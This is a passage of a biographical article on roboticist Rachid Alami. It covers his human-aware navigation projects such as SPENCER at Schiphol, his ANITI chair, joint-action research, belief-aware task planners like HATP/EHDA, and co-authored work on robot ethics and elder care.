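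An internal planning document, LAAS-CNRS's *Fiche de demande de soutien Com2I*, confirms that LAAS coordinated the project. The only address CORDIS gives for the coordinator is in Paris, where the CNRS has its headquarters. The project ran from January 2004 to February 2008, according to Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft's *The cognitive robot companion*. Alami's project list gives 2002 as the start, perhaps because he included the preparation.

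The partners included Hertfordshire, KTH in Stockholm, EPFL in Lausanne, the universities of Amsterdam, Bielefeld and Karlsruhe, and a Fraunhofer institute in Stuttgart. They combined their work in three main experiments, which FET11's *Can't make your kids tidy up their room?* summarises. In the first, a person showed a robot around a home and it built up a model of the rooms and what they were for. The second was about fetching and carrying things in cooperation with a person. In the third, robots learned to arrange and handle objects, and one could repeat cooking tasks that someone had taught it. The summary gives no success rates, so it is hard to judge how reliable the robots were.

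LAAS hosted one of the three experiments on Jido, a mobile robot with a Mitsubishi arm. This was almost certainly the fetch-and-carry experiment, since LAAS-CNRS's project poster, *COGNIRON*, describes Jido fetching and carrying. LAAS engineers also adapted their navigation software for a second experiment, on a robot at Bielefeld.

A robot that hands things to people will eventually touch them, even if a penalty for coming too close makes contact less likely. PHRIENDS, a European project that ran from October 2006 to October 2009, addressed the safety and dependability of such physical interaction. LAAS contributed human-aware planning for movement and handling objects, and the team extended Jido's abilities during the project.

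By 2011 Alami had two main uses in mind. One was helping elderly or disabled people, for example by fetching something out of reach so that they would not have to wait for a carer. He did not expect a robot to replace nurses or family. The other was a robot co-worker for professionals who had no time to program it and no keyboard at hand. It would work next to them and always had to be ready to get out of the way. SAPHARI, another European project, developed the co-worker idea from 2011 to 2015, and LAAS worked on the robot's planning and decisions.

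### SPENCER at Schiphol

The three-year European project SPENCER applied human-aware planning at Schiphol, near Amsterdam, one of Europe's busiest airports. The Dutch airline KLM wanted to help passengers who risked missing a connection, and the project set out to build a robot that could lead them through the terminal.

The project had a budget of €4 million, according to CNRS News' *Navigating the Crowd with SPENCER* (2016). The University of Freiburg coordinated it and worked on detecting people and groups. Örebro University in Sweden made the maps, and the Swiss company BlueBotics built the robot. The other members were KLM, the University of Twente, two more German universities (TU Munich and RWTH Aachen) and the CNRS, which took part through LAAS and ISIR, a robotics institute in Paris where Raja Chatila then worked. LAAS was responsible for the robot's decisions and movement. It also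 set up a room in Toulouse where the partners could combine their software and test it as a whole.

In *SPENCER*, Triebel, Arras and colleagues described a robot about as tall as a person, with a touch screen, a boarding-pass reader and a simple head. They deliberately kept its human likeness abstract because a more lifelike robot would lead people to expect abilities it did not have.

The LAAS planner kept the robot at a comfortable distance from people. It avoided abrupt changes of direction and adjusted the speed early when a collision was likely. If the robot had to approach someone, it slowed down and tried to enter their field of view first. It also matched its pace to the passengers behind it, but went slightly faster to hurry them along if they were late.

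The robot had cameras all around, so it had no technical need to move its head. Alami's team used the head for signals. The robot turned its head before a corner, like a car's indicator, and looked at people who came close, to show that it had detected them and would stop or go around them.

A guide robot also has to decide what to do when a passenger stops following. The robot cannot observe whether the passenger has given up or is only tying a shoelace, so the researchers treated the passenger's intention as a hidden variable. The planner keeps a probability for each explanation, updates it as the robot watches the passenger, and uses it to choose the next action. They had tested this successfully with one person. For groups they used a cruder rule, which counted everyone as following as long as one person was, so the robot could in principle leave some of the group behind.

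The robot first went to Schiphol in December 2015, and the final tests took place in March 2016. KLM (2016) reported that it scanned passengers' boarding passes, led them to the right gate and told them how far they still had to go. In Örebro University's *Spencer*, project manager Kai Arras called SPENCER a tremendous success and said it had operated safely and without disruption in a major airport.

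The published evidence is limited by comparison. *A guide robot at the airport* (2017), a two-page report of first results from the field trial, covers nine groups of passengers. Nine successful trips would show that the robot could do the job, but would be too few to rule out a fault that occurred once in fifty trips. Rackham made 832 trips in two weeks, although in a much smaller and more predictable place.

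CNRS News expected a commercial version to reach airports, stations or shopping malls once the project's managers gave final approval. KLM was more cautious, which was more realistic given the size of the trial. Its manager for product innovation, Laila Ben Salah, said in Future Travel Experience's *Spencer project reaches milestone as socially aware robot guides KLM passengers* (2016) that SPENCER was a research project and not ready for the market. The partners still had to evaluate the results and do more tests before deciding whether to continue.

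### MuMMER and social navigation since 2016

The European project MuMMER, which began in March 2016, moved the guide robot to a shopping mall. LAAS worked on how the robot made decisions and on linking those decisions to dialogue and movement.

A mall robot can often help by giving directions instead of leading the way, so the visitor's viewpoint matters. Pointing at an escalator is of little use if a pillar blocks the visitor's view of it. In 2019, Jules Waldhart, Clodic and Alami worked on improving the robot's route directions by reasoning about what it and the visitor can both see. The project's user research included a four-phase qualitative study, also from 2019, of whether a mall robot should guide people as a human does.

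Research on socially aware navigation has grown a great deal since Sisbot's first planner. *A Survey on Socially Aware Robot Navigation* (2023), which Alami wrote with Phani-Teja Singamaneni and others, cites more than 200 works, on subjects from dense crowds to flying robots that work beside people. Some of Alami's later papers return to earlier problems. The hidden zones of 2007 were places where a person could not see the robot. In 2022 Alami, Singamaneni and Anthony Favier studied the reverse case, where someone may be standing out of the robot's view. A 2023 study tested head gaze again, this time in a corridor. The group has also built simulated people who react to a robot, so that researchers can test it on awkward encounters before it is used in public.

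Airports are still hard for robots. *Walking with Robots* (2026), a video study of robots in transit spaces, followed a self-driving cleaning robot as it swept in front of an airport gate, until a supervisor had to take over and steer it away. Cleaning staff often step in when the robot gets too close to people, and they prefer to run it at night. Part of the difficulty is that a gate can fill or empty within minutes, so the right behaviour changes with the flight schedule. A planner that only keeps the robot at a distance from each person does not account for these changes.

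People also move while the robot carries out its plan, so it has to predict where they will go. In a wide hall a wrong guess usually causes a small detour, but in a corridor the robot and the person may both step to the same side and block each other. Alami and four colleagues, including Andrew Stratton and Christoforos Mavrogiannis, studied how the quality of these predictions affects navigation in constrained spaces, and presented the work at the HRI conference in Edinburgh in March 2026. According to LAAS-CNRS, the same five also published a dataset that year on social navigation, covering two kinds of robot and two cultures. Such data could help in choosing the weights in a planner like Sisbot's, since people in different countries may differ on how close a robot should come.

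## What was his chair at ANITI, and what does he do now?

In 2019, Alami took up a chair at ANITI, the Artificial and Natural Intelligence Toulouse Institute, where he worked on how a robot can estimate what people know, want and may decide to do. A robot has to predict where someone will walk in order to pass them in a corridor, but it also needs this broader estimate to cook or build something with them.

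ANITI is one of four French institutes for interdisciplinary research on AI. The others are in Paris, Grenoble and Nice. ANITI's *General Overview* (2020) gives the institute's main interest as hybrid AI, which combines programs that reason from explicit models with programs that learn from data. Most of Alami's earlier work was on the first kind.

In *ANITI Chair on Cognitive and Interactive Robotics*, Alami defined the chair's topic as the decisions a robot has to make when it shares a task and a space with people. He planned to test the results on robots that work beside people in industry, robots that assist frail people, and service robots in public places. The robot would also learn new abilities over time, but people still had to be able to understand and verify its decisions.

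Alami had four co-chairs, all from Toulouse. François Félix Ingrand, who had worked with him on plan-merging, studies how to verify robot software. Thierry Siméon works on motion planning and Arthur Bit-Monnot on planning and scheduling. Aurélie Clodic studies how people and robots do things together.

Alami, Ingrand and colleagues report in *ANITI Chair on Cognitive and Interactive Robotics* that seven doctoral students had finished their theses by late 2023 and seven more were working on theirs. Five of the finished theses had begun between 2016 and 2018, before ANITI existed, so only part of the credit for them belongs to the chair.

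One of the ongoing theses is an example of hybrid AI in practice. Smail Ait Bouhsain, working with Siméon and Alami, returned to the problem of combining task planning with motion planning. A planner can waste a lot of time looking for paths that don't exist. Ait Bouhsain trained a neural network to predict in advance whether the robot can pick up an object and put it down in a given place, and which grasps would work for each action. The robot can move the object only if at least one grasp works for both. For example, it may be able to grip a mug from the side but need a grip from above to set it down between two others. The team reported speed-ups of 92% and 94% from these predictions.

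### When the chair ended

Alami held the chair from 2019 to 2024, according to his LAAS-CNRS home page, though his LAAS-CNRS biography still lists it as current. The home page is almost certainly right, because Alami lists ANITI among his past projects in *Current Projects*.

ANITI also chose a new set of chairs in 2024, when it became one of France's "AI clusters". It received 51 proposals and reports 18 new chairs, but its breakdown by type adds up to 19. Gratton and Redon (2024), the institute's scientific director and director of operations, also give 19.

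Ludovic Righetti and Olivier Stasse hold the two new robotics chairs, according to LAAS-CNRS's *Inauguration of the Jorowila IRP*. Stasse's chair, C3PO, is closer to Alami's subject because it concerns robots that can talk with the people they work beside. ANITI's *Objectives of the chair* lists 13 lead and associate investigators for it, but not Alami. His home page calls him a member of ANITI, so he may still have a looser connection.

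### Aurélie Clodic and joint action

Clodic has worked with Alami for about twenty years. For her doctorate, which she received in 2007, she built parts of the software that let robots such as the museum guide Rackham carry out an activity with a person. She has been a research engineer at LAAS since 2012 and earned a bachelor's degree in psychology in 2018.

She and Alami study *joint action*, in which two or more agents coordinate in space and time to do something together. Two people carrying a table downstairs have to attend to the same things, such as the next step, show each other that they are still taking part, and adjust when the other slows down. People do this with glances and small movements that they hardly notice. A robot does it only if someone has worked out what the signals are for and programmed them.

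Philosophers and psychologists had been studying these questions for years, so Alami and Clodic sought them out. In 2014 they began a series of workshops called "Towards a Framework for Joint Action". There were nine, according to Alami's description of the chair. From 2017 to 2021 they also worked on JointAction4HRI, a French project that joined LAAS with the Institut Jean Nicod, a philosophy laboratory in Paris, and CLLE, a psychology laboratory in Toulouse. Alami's team described its approach as constructive, meaning that it adapted concepts from the study of human joint action into mechanisms for a robot.

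One such concept is commitment. If a robot helps someone lift a table and then leaves to recharge, the person has not only predicted its behaviour wrongly but also been let down. Víctor Fernández-Castro, a philosopher, studied commitments between people and robots as a postdoctoral researcher with the team. LAAS-CNRS's *WP4 Joint Action Planning and Execution* describes later work on the idea, including a 2023 proof of concept by Ely Repiso, Guillaume Sarthou and Clodic.

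*Addressing joint action challenges in HRI*, the main joint publication, appeared in *Acta Psychologica* in 2022. Its eight authors were the psychologists Kathleen Belhassein, Michèle Guidetti and Hélène Cochet, the philosophers Fernández-Castro and Elisabeth Pacherie, and the roboticists Amandine Mayima, Clodic and Alami. Belhassein, the first author, wrote her prize-winning thesis on how a robot should communicate to make joint action efficient, fluid and lasting.

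The collaboration also influenced how the team's robots talk. Sarthou and others wrote a program that finds an unambiguous description of an object. The description can refer to visible features, as in "the pen in the blue cup", or to something the robot and the person did earlier, as in "the knife with which Tony prepared the salad". The second description works only if the listener remembers the salad, so the robot needs a record of what that person has experienced.

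### Planning for someone the robot doesn't control

Keeping such a record is part of *theory of mind*, the ability to represent what another agent knows, believes and wants. Psychologists test it in children with a story in which a character puts an object away and leaves, and someone else moves it. The child has to say where the character will look for the object when they return. A child who names the new place has not separated what the character believes from what is true.

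Most planners would fail this test. Alami's group had been developing a planner called HATP, for Human-Aware Task Planner, since 2006. It broke a shared task into smaller ones and made a single plan for both partners, assuming the person would do whatever part they were given. HATP/EHDA, which Guilhem Buisan, Anthony Favier, Mayima and Alami presented in 2022, drops that assumption. EHDA refers to emulating human decisions and actions.

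HATP/EHDA has separate models of the robot and the person. Each model covers that agent's beliefs, possible actions, remaining tasks and reactions to events. The planner chooses an action for the robot, then works out what the person might do next, given the person's beliefs and tasks. If there are three reasonable possibilities, the plan splits into three branches, and the planner continues along each one. The finished plan is a tree that gives the robot a response to every choice the model allows the person.

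*ANITI Chair on Cognitive and Interactive Robotics* (Alami, Ingrand and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a robot that has to build a stack of coloured cubes but can't reach one of the red ones. It can move to the cube, ask a person for a moment's help, or ask the person to share the whole task. The person may agree to help and then do something different, so the tree has a branch for that.

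### Whether to mention the salt

In the first version of HATP/EHDA, the planner updated the person's beliefs whenever the robot did something, even if the person was in another room. Favier, Shekhar and Alami corrected this in *Robust Planning for Human-Robot Joint Tasks* (2022) by separating *observable* facts, which a person can check by looking, from *inferrable* facts, which a person can learn only by watching the action that caused them or by being told.

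In their example, a person and a robot make pasta. The robot has to salt the water and turn on the stove. The person fetches the pasta from the next room, but can pour it in only once the water is salted and the stove is on. While the person is away, the robot does both its tasks.

| Fact | In reality | What the person believes on returning |
|---|---|---|
| The stove is on | True | True, because they can see it |
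| The water is salted | True | False, because they can't see it |

The person now falsely believes that the robot hasn't added the salt. If the robot stays silent, the person will keep holding the pasta and waiting. The robot has nothing left to do, so it waits too, and they never finish making dinner.

The planner has to detect this in advance. Let *s* be the true state of the kitchen and *b* the state the person believes in, and write A(*x*) for the set of actions the person could take if *x* were true. A difference between *s* and *b* is *relevant* if

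A(*b*) ≠ A(*s*),

or if some action would have a different effect in the two states. Here "pour in the pasta" belongs to A(*s*) but not to A(*b*), so the difference is relevant and the robot should speak.

The planner then searches for the fewest facts the robot needs to tell the person. It tries correcting one fact in *b*, then two, and stops when the remaining errors no longer matter. Here, one sentence about the salt is enough. The robot doesn't mention the stove, which the person can see. If the robot had also moved a spoon that nobody needed, it would not correct the person's mistaken belief about the spoon.

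Sometimes the robot doesn't need to speak. In another version, the pasta is already in the kitchen, but the person believes it is in the next room. The old planner sent the person to fetch it from there, and the plan failed. The new one predicts that the person, who is standing in the kitchen, will look around and notice the pasta.

Favier and colleagues compared the planners on the pasta task and on one in which the partners fill boxes with balls and send them off. Each task had 512 starting situations, and in 87.5% of these the person and the robot began with different beliefs. On average, the old planner found a workable plan in 21.8% of cases and the new one in all of them. About 62% of the new plans included speech.

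The perfect score is less impressive than it looks, since the old planner couldn't handle different beliefs during planning. The 62% is more informative because it implies that in at least a quarter of all cases, the partners began with different beliefs and the robot still didn't need to speak. A robot that announced every difference would therefore talk too much. But these were tests of plans, and nobody cooked with the robot, so they don't show whether people would find its remarks well timed.

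The planner also relied on strong assumptions: the robot always knew the true facts, the partners took turns acting, and the person was always certain of their beliefs, even when they were wrong. It was also short-sighted, because the robot would correct any mistaken belief that changed the person's options, even if the mistake would have done no harm.

### From false beliefs to uncertainty

Alami and his colleagues have since worked on several of these limits. In 2024 he and Favier published a model in which the person and the robot can act at the same time. *An Epistemic Human-Aware Task Planner which Anticipates Human Beliefs and Decisions* (Shekhar, Favier and Alami, 2024) deals with people who are unsure.

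In their example, a red cube and a yellow cube are on the main table, and a white cube is on another table. The partners have to sort the cubes into two boxes according to which table they came from, and either box can be used for either table. While the person goes to fetch the white cube, the robot puts the red one in box 1.

When the person comes back, the red cube is gone. They can guess that it is in a box, but if the boxes are opaque they can't tell which, so they don't know where to put the white one. In the notation of epistemic logic, where K means "knows", R is the robot and H the human,

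K<sub>R</sub>(red in box 1), but ¬K<sub>H</sub>(red in box 1) and ¬K<sub>H</sub>(red in box 2).

The planner represents this as a set of possible worlds, one for each thing the robot might have done while the person was away. When the person returns, it removes every world that they can rule out by looking. Only the real one is left if the boxes are transparent, but several remain if they are opaque, and the robot can then tell the person where the red cube is or wait for them to ask. It can also hold the yellow cube until the person is back and then put it in box 1 while they watch, which shows them without speaking that this box belongs to the main table.

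For this, the robot needs a third model, of what the person expects it to do. In Dublin in June 2026, Gabriele Sartor and Alami presented a planner that takes the partners' expectations into account.

Other researchers doubt that theory of mind is the right foundation. According to *Beyond Theory of Mind in Robotics* (2026), the false-belief test brought into the field the idea that one agent understands another by inferring what is in its mind purely from its behaviour. This applies only partly to the Toulouse planners, which estimate beliefs mainly from where a person was and what they could see from there. But the planners do reduce a mind to a list of facts, and a belief stays on the list until something changes it, so they cannot represent a cook who simply forgets about the salt.

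### His present work

Alami is now a CNRS senior scientist emeritus, a title that allows retired researchers to continue their work. LAAS-CNRS doesn't say when he received it. An older version of his home page there lists his ANITI chair but not the emeritus title, so he received the title in 2019 or later.

Alami leads the work package on human-centred issues in euROBIN, a European network for robotics and AI that runs from 2022 to 2026. He also takes part in TRAIL, a European research network on transparent and interpretable robots, and in INNOVCARE, which runs until 2028 and studies innovation in elderly care in France and Japan.

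He also contributes to the French programme on "organic robotics", through its project on decision, learning and social interaction. LORIA's *PEPR O2R “Organic Robotics”* dates this project to 2024–2031 and lists four challenges: prediction, communication through several channels, learning, and trust. The project's researchers jointly supervise doctoral students and plan to study people interacting with robots in and outside the laboratory.

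His recent publications include work with large language models. In 2026 Luigi Gargioni, Alami and Daniela Fogli published an architecture for robot coaching in the *International Journal of Social Robotics*, after presenting an early version in Yokohama the year before. The architecture combines a language model with model-based methods, the tradition Alami's planners belong to. A language model copes well with loosely worded requests, and a planner can check that each step is possible before the robot takes it.

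Alami also co-wrote four chapters of *Social Explainable AI*, a book published by Springer in 2026. The book is about explanations that a system and its user build together in conversation. His chapter with Britta Wrede covers the beliefs, goals and decisions involved in managing such a conversation. The problem resembles the one with the salt, because a good explanation depends on what the listener already knows.

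### Ethics and safety

Alami has co-authored more papers on these subjects than he has made statements of his own. In the 2011 interview with Šabanović and Francisco, he treated safety as a serious and open question and said that anyone who puts robots and people together has to think about certifying the system. He also joked that robots were already more autonomous than people think, since they never do what their makers want.

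He said that robots would not replace nurses or relatives in providing care, but argued that robots could give people more dignity by sparing them the wait for help. He called such robots interesting and perhaps useful.

He has since appeared on an episode of the French podcast Investiga'Sciences with the philosopher Thierry Ménissier, who held a chair in ethics and AI at the Grenoble institute. They compared their definitions of a robot and discussed the future of robots in society. In 2022 he also gave keynote lectures at conferences on robot philosophy in Helsinki and on robot ethics and standards in Seoul.

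The co-authored papers go further, but Alami is not the first author of any of them. *In Love with a Corporation without Knowing It* (2020), by Claire Boine, Céline Castets-Renard, Clodic and Alami, is about emotional attachment to machines that companies control. Castets-Renard is a lawyer who held ANITI's chair on law, accountability and social trust in AI, according to ANITI (2019). The title describes the relationship as asymmetrical. The owner of a care robot, for example, may come to trust it like a friend, while the manufacturer can change its behaviour or stop supporting it.

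Alami co-wrote two 2022 papers on building ethics into planning with the logicians Umberto Grandi, Emiliano Lorini and Timothy Parker. One proposes a logic-based method, and the other, which Clodic also co-wrote, deals with several values that apply over time. Such values matter because a plan can reach its goal but do something wrong along the way. For example, if a robot fetches someone's medicine but leaves them alone beside a hot stove, a planner that checks only the final state would miss the danger.

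The most recent paper, *Assistive Robots for Elder Care*, returns to the subject of care. Timothée Dhaussy, Meriem Beghili, Mohamed Chetouani and Alami presented it in Dublin in August 2026, and in the subtitle they urged researchers not to neglect the "invisible labour" of care personnel. In 2011 Alami had talked mainly about the person waiting for help, but this paper is about the staff who give it. Much of their work may never appear in a list of tasks for a robot. For example, a carer who brings someone a glass of water may also notice that the person looks unwell, and could lose that chance if a robot brings the water instead.
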